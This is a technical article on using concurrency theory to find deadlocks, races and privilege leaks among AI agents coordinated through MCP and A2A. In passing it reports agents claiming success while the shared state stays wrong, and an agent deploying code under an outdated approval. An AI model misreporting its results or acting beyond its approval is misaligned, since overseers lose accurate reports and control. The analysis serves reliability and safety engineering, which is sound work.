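# Using concurrency theory to find deadlocks, races and privilege leaks in multi-agent tool orchestration

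## Background: concurrent agents, tool calls and formal models

Concurrency theory studies programs that run at the same time and affect one another. It developed around operating systems, databases and networks, where two programs that each work correctly can still produce a wrong result together if their steps happen in the wrong order. Developers now run several AI agents at once on the same files and servers, and the same faults have returned. Multi-agent tool orchestration means coordinating these agents and the external functions they call. Formal methods built for earlier concurrent systems can describe this coordination mathematically and search it for deadlocks, where agents wait for each other forever; races, where results depend on accidental timing; and privilege leaks, where agents end up with powers nobody gave them.

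### Agents, tool calls and two protocols

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the model chooses by reading a private context, an append-only record of the agent's instructions, past actions and their results. If someone changes a value after the agent reads it, the old value stays in the record, and the model keeps treating it as true until a new read or a message corrects it.

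A tool call is a request by an agent to run an outside function. Some calls only read data, such as listing files, and others change data or act on the world. Lyu and colleagues treat tool calls as the only channel through which an agent sees or changes anything it shares with others. This simplifies formal work, because a description of the system can focus on the calls and omit most of what happens inside the language model. Orchestration is the set of rules and code that determine when each agent acts, which tools it uses, and which agents it waits for. A central program, the orchestrator, often holds these rules, though developers can spread them across the agents.

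The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In its July 2026 release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, the application around the language model, and servers, which offer tools, readable data and prompt templates. The host runs one client, a small connector, for each server. A tool call carries the tool's name and arguments, and the reply carries content and can flag an error. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the language model may pick tools on its own, but a human should always be able to refuse a call. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the current version has no sessions, so every request stands alone, and a server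 that needs memory between calls gives the agent an identifier to pass back as an argument. MCP therefore does not itself tie a deployment to an earlier approval, so the host or the server has to do it.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets one agent give tasks to another. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant manager's agent that orders an ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A and reads its own inventory through MCP. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, lists the four objects the standard defines: an Agent Card, which describes an agent and how to reach it; a Task; a Message; and an Artifact, the output of a task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents their fields and the operations to fetch, list and cancel tasks. The agent that gives a task can observe the task's states but not the other agent's tools,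 memory or plan. A task can complete, fail, be canceled or be rejected, and it can pause for more input or for authorization. By default, the sender of a message waits until the task ends or pauses.

### A release team of three agents

In this example, a software team has three agents. The developer agent changes code. The build agent compiles and tests the code and deploys finished releases, and the reviewer agent reads each release and approves or rejects it. They share a repository lock, a build-server lock and a version file. A lock is a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. An agent must hold the repository lock to fetch or change the code, and the build-server lock to use the server. The version file contains the number of the latest release, and no lock protects it. Only the build agent may call the deploy tool, which makes a release available to users, and only after the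 reviewer agent has approved that release.

A state of this system consists of everything that affects what can happen next: who holds each lock, the number in the version file, which releases have approval, which messages are in transit, and how far each agent has got. A transition is a single step from one state to another, such as taking a lock. An interleaving is one possible order of the concurrent agents' steps.

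Suppose the version file contains 7, and the developer agent and the build agent each have to raise the number by one. Each needs three steps: read the number, work out the new one, write it back. Choosing which three of the six positions go to the developer agent settles the whole order, so the number of interleavings is

$$\frac{6!}{3!\,3!} = 20.$$

In two of the 20 interleavings, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the file ends at 9, as it should. In the other 18, both agents read 7 and write 8, so two different releases carry the same number. With ten steps each, two agents have 184,756 interleavings, and three have about 5.55 trillion.

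These counts are not probabilities. If the developer agent normally finishes minutes before the build agent starts, nearly every test run takes the same harmless order, and the 18 bad ones appear only when a slow network or a long model reply makes the two agents overlap. If the fault appears in 1% of runs, 100 independent tests have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it, and it takes 299 tests to bring that chance below 5%. These figures are optimistic because tests on the same quiet machine tend to repeat the same timings, so they are hardly independent.

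Some ordering faults are common. On ten workloads that Lyu and colleagues chose because the agents would collide, agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials. Testing finds such faults quickly if the test checks the final state instead of relying on the agents' reports of success.

### Deadlock, livelock, race and privilege leak

A deadlock is a state in which unfinished agents wait for each other and none can act. For example, the developer agent takes the repository lock and then asks for the build-server lock to test its change. Meanwhile, the build agent has taken the build-server lock and asks for the repository lock to fetch the code. Neither releases the lock it holds. Agents can also deadlock without locks, as when two agents each send the other an A2A task and wait for the result, and neither can serve a request while it waits.

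A programmer might repair this by telling each agent to release its lock and start again if it cannot get the other one. But if the two agents stay in step, each will repeatedly take one lock, fail to get the other and release the first. This is a livelock, a run in which agents keep acting but make no progress. Lyu and colleagues describe a livelock that involves no locks. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, the other must set *y* to half of *x*, and the system notifies each agent of every write by the other so that it can correct its own result. Each correction makes the other agent's result out of date. The two agents would have finished immediately if they had run one after the other, in either order.

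The duplicate release number is a race: a fault in which the result depends on the order of steps that nothing controls. Lyu and colleagues recorded a less obvious race on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs packaged software. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image. Another had to set up a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of live traffic, using whatever image the service was running at the time. The repairing agent listed the services before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds the other agent read the faulty image, at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from it, and at 8.2 seconds the repairing agent fixed the services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still running the faulty image. This could not have happened if one agent had finished before the other started, whichever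 went first. The agents also never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own files to change would not have helped.

A privilege leak is an execution in which an agent gains data or powers that nobody granted it. In a simple case from the release team, the build agent pastes its server password into a message, which lets the developer agent deploy. Timing can also cause a leak. For example, the reviewer agent approves release 8, the developer agent then changes the code, and the build agent deploys the changed code under the old approval. The A2A standard leaves room for this kind of leak. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a task can stop and ask for authorization, but that the standard, by design, does not specify what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it.

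Checking a system for any of these failures requires a definition of correct behaviour. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as "the build agent never deploys a release without approval". One finite run that contains an unapproved deployment refutes it. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as "the reviewer agent eventually answers every request". No finite run can refute it, because the agent might still answer later. Freedom from deadlock is a safety property in this sense, because a finite run can end in the stuck state. Livelock, in contrast, violates liveness. Engineers often replace "eventually" with a deadline such as "within ten minutes", which turns the liveness property into a safety property that they can check from a log.

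### Three families of formal model

A process calculus is a small formal language for processes that run in parallel and exchange messages. Each party is written as a term built from a few operators: do one action and then continue, run side by side, keep a channel private, and make copies. *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) models MCP in the π-calculus, a process calculus in which processes can also send each other channels, so connections can change during a run. Its term for a tool with side effects waits for a call, then for an approval, and then either executes or reports a cancellation. Fixed rules turn this term into a graph whose arrows are labelled with actions, and every path to the execution passes through the approval. A proof can show that a property holds on every path, or that two processes are bisimilar, which means that each can match every step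 of the other and go on matching afterwards. Somebody has to find such a proof, but it can cover infinitely many executions.

Session types put part of this work into a programming language's type checker. A session type states which messages a party may send and receive, and in what order. In the notation of Dardha and Pérez (2021), in *Comparing type systems for deadlock freedom*, an exclamation mark means send, a question mark means receive, ⊕ means choose one of the listed options and & means accept whichever option the other side chooses. The build agent's side of an approval would be

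$$!\text{Release}.\,\&\{\text{approve}: \text{end},\ \text{reject}: \text{end}\}$$

and the reviewer agent's side is its mirror image,

$$?\text{Release}.\,\oplus\{\text{approve}: \text{end},\ \text{reject}: \text{end}\}.$$

The type checker takes a program and a type for each end of each channel, and accepts or rejects the program before it runs. With more than two parties, programmers can write one protocol for the whole conversation and derive each party's type from it. Acceptance guarantees that messages match and follow the protocol. It does not guarantee freedom from deadlock, because two participants can follow the protocol in each of two conversations and still block, each waiting for the other in a different conversation. Dardha and Pérez compare stricter type systems that rule this out. They also distinguish deadlock freedom from lock freedom, which is stronger. If the developer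 and build agents exchange messages forever while the reviewer agent waits for a release that never arrives, the system is deadlock-free because some agents keep running, but it is not lock-free.

Model checking needs less ingenuity from its user. A model checker takes a finite model of the system and a property, and searches every reachable state of the model for violations. It either confirms that the property holds in the model or returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to a violation. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, wrote four ordering faults of agent systems in the specification language TLA+. Its checker, TLC, produced a counterexample for each from models with two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations, so small models can expose real patterns of failure. A confirmation from a small model is weaker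 evidence, because it covers only the agents, values and steps that the model includes. Adding more of these makes the number of states grow very fast. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that had applied model checking to realistic long tasks, in which a plan may have hundreds of actions.

### How agents differ from ordinary processes

All three families predate language models, and agents don't fit some of their usual assumptions well. The most visible difference is timing. Tool calls finish in milliseconds, while model calls take seconds to minutes (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). While one agent writes code that uses a function, another can rename the function, so the first agent's code is already broken when it is finished. Long model calls can also make agents wait a long time for locks. Lyu and colleagues tried two-phase locking, a standard database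 method, with each agent holding its locks until its whole task was done. On workloads where the agents' work collided, they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average and ran only 1.04 times as fast as the same agents run one at a time.

An agent's choices are also hard to predict. The same prompt can lead it to start a deployment one day and ask a question the next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes one approach, which represents the language model as a nondeterministic choice in a finite state machine, meaning that any of the listed outcomes may occur. A check then covers every listed outcome, including those the real model would almost never choose, so some counterexamples will look far-fetched. That seems acceptable for a deploy tool. Khan assumes instead that the same inputs always give the same output. This fits systems that record and replay a run, but Khan accepts that deployed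 models do not behave this way. The available tools can also change, since an MCP server may add or withdraw them while agents are running.

Agents mostly talk to each other in natural language. For example, a session type may offer a reviewer agent two labels, approve and reject, but the agent may write "fine by me once the tests pass". Software then has to decide which label the message matches, if either, and a proof about the labels holds only if that decision is right. A type checker also cannot inspect a language model in advance as it inspects a program. *Concordat* (2026) therefore enforces session types during the run, changing what the model is offered at each turn.

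Some tool calls have effects that nobody can undo. Databases recover from conflicts by undoing one party's work, but Khan notes that an agent's committed effect may be an email or a payment. Lyu and colleagues have each tool prepare an inverse action before it runs, such as restoring a saved copy of a database that the agent is about to delete. This works for many tools, but not for a message that a customer has already read. Retries can also duplicate effects. When the connection carrying an MCP reply breaks, the client has to send the request again under a new ID. If the build agent's deploy call had already gone through, the release goes out twice unless the server can recognise the repeat.

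## Deciding which agent failures are concurrency failures

Before building a formal model of a failing agent team, a developer should find out whether the failure depends on the order in which the agents act. A lock will not help if a reviewer agent misreads a test log, for example, while a missing lock remains a problem even with a better language model. Researchers disagree about how often agent failures depend on order.

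### A test that changes only the order

A failure is a concurrency failure if, with the agents' behaviour fixed and only the order of the steps changed, one possible order gives a correct result and another does not. If every order fails, the fault usually lies in what the agents chose to do.

To run the test, a developer records every model reply, tool call and value read by an agent in a failed run, then replays the run in a different order, using the recorded replies instead of live model calls and harmless copies of the tools. The new order must be one that could really happen, so each agent's steps stay in sequence and no message arrives before it is sent. Without these limits, if a build agent planned badly and deployed before testing, the replay could swap the two steps and make the mistake look like a concurrency failure.

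In the release team's privilege leak, the build agent deploys code that the developer agent changed after the approval. If the agents take the same steps but the deployment comes before the change, the approved code goes out. The leak is therefore a concurrency failure, because it depends on the order of the steps. But if the reviewer agent sees a failed test in the log and approves the release anyway, the failure is not a concurrency failure, because reordering the steps would not prevent it.

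The duplicate release number is harder to classify. In the recorded run, both agents wrote 8. To test whether order caused this, the developer should replay the agents one after the other, keeping fixed the rule by which each agent turns what it reads into what it does, which here is "add one". The second agent then reads 8 and writes 9. If the developer replays the recorded writes instead, the second agent reads 8 and still writes 8, so the failure seems unrelated to order. Let *r* be the agents' rules and σ the order of steps. A failure under σ is a concurrency failure if the system, with the same *r*, could also have followed an order σ′ that succeeds.

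For an ordinary program, *r* is the code. For a language model nobody can write *r* down, and the model may answer the same input differently each time. The developer then has to compare two failure rates,

$$P(\text{failure}\mid r,\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{failure}\mid r,\sigma').$$

Wherever the new order changes an agent's input, the developer must call the model again several times. The developer must also rerun the old order several times, because one unlucky reply may have caused the original failure.

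Khan measured how often a different input changes an agent's decision. Khan's detector flags a stale read when one agent reads a shared value and another agent changes it before the first has written its own result. For each flagged case, Khan swapped in the newer value, kept the rest of the agent's context the same and asked the model to decide again. In a controlled task, where the agent gave a support ticket one of three priorities, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. Khan also tested cases from multi-agent runs in which the agent had read a value before anyone had written it. An agent reviewing a document changed its verdict in all 43 cases. An engineer agent that could also consult the original ticket changed its answer in 18 of 33 cases. An editor agent that didn't rely on what it had read when writing its text changed its answer in none of 100 cases. The effect of the same kind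 of stale read therefore varies between agents. Each comparison covers a single decision. In a long run, one changed decision alters what the other agents read next, and the number of model calls needed for the test grows quickly.

Some real deadlocks fail the test. If one agent always gives another a task and waits, and the second always needs an answer from the first before it can finish, they will hang in every order because each is waiting for the other. A model checker can find this deadlock, but so will the first ordinary test run that reaches that point.

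### The MAST study

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of why agent teams fail. It presents MAST, a classification of failures, and covers seven open-source systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, HyperAgent repairs code, and AppWorld's agents operate simulated services such as email. AG2 is a general toolkit for conversations between agents, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. Six of these systems, running GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, but the rates are not comparable because each system had its own benchmark.

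Annotators read more than 150 traces (full logs of runs) from five of the systems and derived the failure types from them instead of starting from a list. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each. Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.24 to 0.88 after they rewrote the definitions. High agreement means that the annotators recognised the same symptoms, but it does not establish what caused them.

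MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories. Of the failures that annotators labelled, 41.77% were specification issues, such as repeating finished steps, 36.94% were inter-agent misalignment, and 21.30% were task verification failures. In the final version of the study, which was enlarged to 1,642 traces, the share for misalignment falls to 32.35%.

### Do stale reads explain the misalignment?

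Yang and colleagues attribute all of the 36.9% to "stale reads" and "inconsistent state". They support this with representative scenarios and did not reanalyze MAST's traces. In one scenario, an agent broadcasts a plan, a second agent sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. Every message was correct and only the timing was wrong, but an observer might call this poor communication. They also argue that current benchmarks hide such faults, because a system that completes 70% of its tasks may lose 20% to stale reads without anyone noticing.

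Khan holds that MAST records a different class of failure, mostly mistakes of reasoning and coordination, and that it contains few ordering faults. We can use the definitions of the six misalignment modes to judge between the two, and the last column of this table is a judgement based on them.

| Misalignment mode | Share of all MAST labels | What it means | Could order alone cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
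| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.98% | An agent's action does not fit its own reasoning | No, both belong to one agent |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 11.65% | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information without asking | Rarely |
| Task derailment | 7.15% | Work drifts away from the task | Rarely |
| Conversation reset | 2.33% | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses progress | Possibly |
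| Information withholding | 1.66% | An agent keeps back something that others need | Possibly, if a late message looks like a missing one |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.17% | An agent disregards what another has told it | Yes, if the input arrives after the agent has acted |

The first three modes account for 32.78 of the category's 36.94 percentage points, or 89%. The late correction that Yang and colleagues describe would most naturally be classified as ignored input, the rarest of the six modes. This is strong evidence against treating the whole category as concurrency failures.

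The labels don't settle every case, because they describe symptoms. A stale read could send an agent off course, which an annotator would record as task derailment. Ordering faults could also fall outside the category, for example when an agent repeats a step because it has not yet seen that another agent finished it. Khan therefore ran the stale-read detector on MAST's public traces and found no case in 600, which puts the true rate in traces like these below 0.61% with 95% confidence. Few of those traces had two agents reading and writing the same data in a way that allows a stale read. The 600 are also only 48% of the public set, and Khan's software could read just 13 of AG2's 597 traces and none of AppWorld's. The detector also looks for only one kind of ordering fault.

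Khan's reading fits MAST better. Most of MAST's systems work through dialogue, so their agents seldom change shared data at the same time. Yang and colleagues limit their argument to systems in which agents share changeable data during long model calls, which describes much of MAST's sample poorly. MAST's failure percentages may also not carry over to agents that run separately. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset require a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. These three modes account for 22.8% of MAST's labels.

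Yang and colleagues have better evidence for their wider claim in experiments that changed how agents share work. They cite CAID, a coding system whose agents scored 63.3% when each had a separate working copy and the system checked changes before merging them. With one shared workspace, the agents scored 55.5%, slightly worse than a single agent at 57.2%. The 7.8-point gap is only a rough measure of how much uncontrolled sharing lowers scores, because separate copies change what each agent sees as well as when it sees it. It is still more informative than a relabelled failure category, because it comes from changing the coordination and measuring the result.

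Their figures from another benchmark, Silo-Bench, are harder to interpret. They attribute 37.2% of its failures to agents that submitted an answer too early, and blame the lack of barriers, which are points that every agent must reach before any may continue. A barrier would prevent these failures, but an agent that could have waited and chose not to has also made a bad decision. Only a replay could separate the two causes.

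### Language models as dining philosophers

Deadlock is easier to study in a controlled setting. In the dining philosophers problem, which Dijkstra introduced in 1965, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their right, every fork is taken and nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) puts a language model in each philosopher's seat. At every step, each model is told which forks it holds and whether the forks beside it are free. It can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. A philosopher with both forks eats for one step, then puts them down automatically. In simultaneous mode, all the models choose based on the same state of the table. In sequential mode, they choose in turn and are shown the results of earlier choices.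 There are eight conditions, which combine the two modes with three or five philosophers and with or without short messages to neighbours. Each condition ran for 20 episodes of at most 30 steps.

When the philosophers could not send messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of simultaneous episodes with five philosophers and 95% with three, but never in sequential mode. Allowing messages raised the simultaneous rates to 65% with five and 100% with three. Messages arrived one step late, and the models often did something other than what they had announced. These rates are imprecise because each condition had only 20 episodes. The 95% confidence interval for the 25% rate is about 11% to 47%.

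In one transcript, all three models decided to follow a consistent order, which is close to the textbook remedy, but they got stuck when each took its right fork. The remedy requires a single order for all the forks. If the forks are numbered and everyone starts with the lower-numbered of their two, one philosopher has to start on the opposite side from the others, which prevents a circle of waiting. The deadlock also depended on the order in which the models acted, because the same plans would have let all three eat in turn if one model had taken both forks before its neighbours moved.

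The benchmark probably overstates how often the models would have stayed stuck. It ends an episode as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, on the assumption that none will release it. But releasing a fork is one of the four permitted actions, so the episode can end before a model that would have released its fork does so.

In a later version of the study, Hasan and BusiReddyGari attributed the deadlocks to the rules around the models rather than to the models themselves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of simultaneous episodes with five philosophers, compared with 13.3% for agents that acted at random. The model did worse than chance because its copies reasoned and acted alike. Adding one paragraph to the prompt reduced deadlock to none in 20 episodes, whether the paragraph set the order for picking up forks by seat number or told the models to randomise their timing.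 Exchanging several rounds of messages before anyone acted nearly eliminated deadlock, but required four to five times as many model calls. Twenty episodes without a deadlock are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and a prompt works only as long as every model follows it.

Other models also deadlock. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), which used the agent framework LangGraph, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87% to 90% of five-philosopher episodes both before and after reinforcement learning. Four closed models and Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in less than 54%.

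Agents can stall without being deadlocked. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted deadlocks in 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's sequential episodes of the dining philosophers problem, but their action logs show a different failure. The model spent about 36% of its actions waiting and others trying to take forks it could not get, until time ran out. The agents already moved one at a time and could see the forks beside them, so changing the order of their turns would probably have helped less than choosing different actions.

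### Faults in frameworks and software kits

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented leak is in MCP's TypeScript software development kit. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, a server could send one client's response data to another. The leak occurs when a developer reuses one server object and one transport, the part that carries messages, for several clients. It was most common in stateless deployments, which keep no session for each client. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) adds that when these objects are reused, concurrent requests share tool results and the authentication context, the record of who is making the request.

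Suppose the release team shares such a server with another company. The build agent requests its deployment log, and before the reply is ready, the other company's agent sends its own request. If the shared object now holds the second client's details, the log goes to the wrong company. If the server had answered the first request before the second arrived, each client would have received its own reply. The leak is therefore also a race, which is how OSV classifies it, and it can happen without a language model making a mistake.

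The flaw affects versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, and version 1.26.0 fixes it. According to the security vendor PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, the new version immediately reports an error instead of silently misdirecting data. Developers who upgrade may therefore still need to create separate objects for each client. Some developers may have inherited the flaw through the mcp-handler package, because its versions before 1.1.0 accepted the faulty SDK.

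Shared workspaces cause a less dramatic fault, the stale read, in which an agent works from data that has since changed. Khan built six scenarios from public examples and ran each 100 times in an unmodified version of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents. The detector found no stale reads in the five scenarios whose tools kept no shared data. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and the detector flagged 90 of the 100 runs. In one flagged run, the planner reworded the task description after the executor had read it but before the executor had finished. The planner changed only "plan and execute" to "continue executing", so the stale read probably did no harm. The 90% is therefore an upper limit on the share of runs in which a stale read mattered. The usual fix is to check, before saving an agent's result, whether anything the agent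 read has changed, and to make the agent try again if it has.

Khan also reproduced a lost update in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, and tool calls in LangGraph that took effect in a different order than the agent had chosen. The table sorts these cases, and two from Lyu and colleagues' experiments, by whether a different order would have prevented the failure.

| Case | Would another order avoid it? | Class |
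|---|---|---|
| Every philosopher takes one fork (Hasan and BusiReddyGari) | Yes, if one takes both forks before its neighbours move | Deadlock |
| Agents hold database-style locks until their whole task is done (Lyu and colleagues) | Yes, if one finishes before the other starts | Deadlock |
| A new canary copies a faulty image during a repair (Lyu and colleagues) | Yes, whichever agent goes first | Race |
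| An agent uses an outdated entry in a shared workspace (Khan) | Yes, but only some stale reads change the decision | Race |
| deer-flow loses an update (Khan) | Yes | Race |
| LangGraph's tool calls take effect out of order (Khan) | Yes, if each call finishes before the next begins | Race |
| An MCP server sends one client's data to another (OSV) | Yes, if the server answers one client at a time | Race and privilege leak |
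| Philosophers wait or try for unavailable forks until time runs out (Hasan and BusiReddyGari) | Probably not | Probably not concurrency |
| An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning (Cemri and colleagues) | No | Not concurrency |
| An agent ignores another's input (Cemri and colleagues) | Only if the input arrived too late | Undecided without a replay |

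## Writing a tool protocol as a formal model

A developer who suspects an ordering fault needs a model that contains every order the real system allows. The developer builds it from the protocol's specification and the code around the agents. The model consists of processes, usually one for each agent, server or shared file, and the transitions each process can make.

### From prose and code to transitions

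MCP's specification uses capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. A conforming program has to follow a MUST, may depart from a SHOULD for a good reason, and is free to choose under a MAY. In the model, a MUST becomes a single transition, while a SHOULD or a MAY becomes at least two, one for programs that follow the rule and one for programs that don't. If a developer models every SHOULD as a MUST, the resulting proofs may not hold for real servers that depart from a SHOULD.

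In code, the steps that matter are those that touch something shared. When an agent raises the version number, calculating the new number touches nothing shared, so the model can join that step to the read. This cuts the interleavings of the developer agent and the build agent from 20 to six, four of which still produce a duplicate number. Joining the read to the write as well would leave two interleavings, both correct, and the model would no longer show a race that the system still has. A call to a language model also needs separate steps for sending the context and acting on the reply, because other agents can act in between.

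Under the Model Context Protocol's transport rules, only clients send requests and only servers send responses, but both can send notifications, which are one-way messages. The model therefore represents each connection as two channels, one in each direction, and needs no branch in which a server sends the agent a request.

### Ordering rules in MCP

Every request carries an identifier, which the response repeats. The base rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) only require an identifier to differ from those of the sender's other requests that still await a response, so a client can reuse it later. Model checking depends on this reuse because a finite model has a limited supply of identifiers. A cancelled request may never get a response, so on a strict reading its identifier never becomes free. A model with three identifiers can therefore stall after three cancellations, but this is a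 result of the model's limited supply and not evidence of a flaw in MCP.

The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions and the opening handshake, and every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. A model of this version therefore has no session start or end. A client may interleave unrelated requests on one connection, and requests can come in any order unless the application enforces one. If the build agent has to run the tests before it deploys, that rule belongs in the model of the release team.

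Cancellation is harder to model. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a timeout for every request but gives no length. If a request times out, the client should cancel it and stop waiting. The server should then stop work and send no response, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished the work or cannot cancel the request. Suppose the build agent calls the deploy tool for release 8, times out and cancels.

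| Order of events | Is release 8 out? | What the build agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| The cancellation arrives before the deployment starts | No | Nothing |
| The cancellation arrives during the deployment | Yes, no or partly | Usually nothing |
| The deployment finishes, then the cancellation arrives, and the server drops its response | Yes | Nothing |
| The server sends its response, then the cancellation arrives | Yes | At most a late response, which it should ignore |

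The build agent cannot tell these cases apart, and if it tries again, it may deploy the release twice. Both sides must handle the crossing "gracefully", but the cancellation rules give the client no way to find out whether the tool took effect. The second case can occur because the Model Context Protocol's Ruby software kit does not stop a tool's code by force, as the kit's *Cancellation* guide explains. A long-running tool has to check for itself whether the client has cancelled.

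When MCP runs over HTTP, the client cancels a request by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A network fault can therefore cancel a deployment that no one meant to cancel. The model must include a branch for a broken connection at every point between request and response.

The list of tools can also change while agents run. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025, a server that has declared that it can announce such changes should do so. In the current version, clients have to opt in to these notices, and the protocol's Python kit sends each notice once, with no replay after a broken connection. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP*, a feature request, that its command-line version ignored the notices until the session restarted. A model should therefore keep the agent's copy of the list separate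 from the server's and let the copy go out of date. The protocol's current rules for tools simplify the model by forbidding the list to change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on tool annotations lists four yes-or-no hints about a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. A tool without annotations counts as one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside parties. Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The hints can still shrink a model. The order of two read-only calls makes no difference, so the checker can skip one order. But if a tool marked as read-only actually writes, skipping an order can hide a race.

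### Long-running tasks in MCP and A2A

A deployment may take too long for an ordinary response. Under *Tasks*, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol, the server can answer a tool call with a task identifier, and the client then asks for the task's state at intervals. A task is working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. The diagram in the protocol's C# kit shows tasks moving back and forth between working and waiting for input, but ending only from the working state. However, the extension's text allows a server to mark a task as failed at any time after its lifetime runs out, even if the task is waiting for input. The model should follow the text and include a transition from waiting for input to failed.

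A task can be marked "completed" even if the tool reported an error, because "failed" covers only errors in the protocol. A completed release task therefore doesn't guarantee that the release is out, and the model needs to distinguish completion with a tool error from completion without one. The model must also allow for a delay in the visible state. A server may acknowledge the client's answer to a question before the task's state changes, so the next poll may return the same question. The client can recognise the repeat by the question's key, which the server never reuses for another question within the task.

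When a client cancels a task, the server has to acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work, so the task may still complete. The client is allowed to delete everything it knows about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A build agent that does this may never learn that the release went out.

A2A tasks can also end in rejection or pause for authorization. Because the agent that gives a task sees only the task's states, the model can reduce the other agent to a small nondeterministic state machine. The model also has to include the sender's default wait, because deadlocks consist of waits. A2A doesn't specify the scope or lifetime of an authorization. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes A2A as a standard for agents that all answer to one person or organisation, with no rules for two independent orchestrators that try to change the same thing.

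### What to keep and what to leave out

The formal model represents a language model's reply as a nondeterministic choice among outcomes that the developer lists. The reviewer agent's list needs more than "approve" and "reject", because the agent may also write something that the software cannot classify, answer twice or not answer at all. A check covers only the listed outcomes, so leaving one out can hide a fault, just as leaving out a transition can.

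Most models contain no clock, so a timeout becomes a branch that an agent can take at any moment while it waits. This covers every delay, including some that would never occur. A failed tool call needs two branches, one for failure before the tool changed anything and one for failure afterwards.

Message queues need a limit to keep the model finite. A queue that holds at most *b* messages of *m* kinds has

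$$1+m+m^2+\dots+m^b$$

possible contents. With four kinds and a limit of three, that makes 85, or 7,225 for two queues together. With a limit of five, two queues have about 1.86 million. The developer also has to decide what happens when a queue is full. If the sender waits, the model may deadlock where the real system, with its larger queue, would not. If the queue drops the message, the model loses messages that the real system would deliver. When a counterexample disappears at a higher limit, the limit probably caused it.

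The model can leave out most data, including the source code and the test log. It treats the reviewer agent's reading of the log as part of the agent's choice. For safety properties, leaving out data is sound as long as the smaller model can still do everything the real system can. It may also do more, which causes some false alarms. But a liveness property such as "every request gets an answer" would fail if the smaller model added a run in which the reviewer agent postpones its answer forever. The developer then has to assume that the agent eventually answers, and state this assumption with the result.

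### Approving and deploying in the π-calculus

The release team's approval fits in three short processes. In the notation below, *a*!⟨*x*⟩ means send *x* on channel *a*, *a*?(*x*) means receive a value and call it *x*, a full stop means "and then", + means a choice, | means side by side, and 0 means stop. The symbol τ stands for an internal step that other processes cannot observe, and (ν*k*) creates a private channel *k*. The build agent *B*, the reviewer agent *R* and the deploy tool *T* are

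$$B=(\nu k)\;\mathit{review}!\langle 8,k\rangle.\;k?(d).\;[d=\mathit{yes}]\;\mathit{deploy}!\langle 8\rangle.\;0$$

$$R=\mathit{review}?(x,c).\;(\tau.\,c!\langle \mathit{yes}\rangle.\,0\;+\;\tau.\,c!\langle \mathit{no}\rangle.\,0)$$

$$T=\mathit{deploy}?(x).\;\mathit{run}!\langle x\rangle.\;0$$

and the whole system is

$$(\nu\,\mathit{deploy})(B\mid T)\mid R.$$

The reviewer agent is outside the scope of the channel *deploy*, so it cannot call the tool unless another process sends it that channel.

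1. *B* sends the number 8 and the private channel *k* to *R*. Only *B* and *R* now know *k*, so no other process can forge the answer.
2. *R* takes one of its two τ steps. This is the language model's decision.
3. *R* sends "yes" or "no" on *k*.
4. After "yes", *B* calls the deploy tool, and *T* performs *run* with 8. After "no", the condition in square brackets fails and *B* goes no further.

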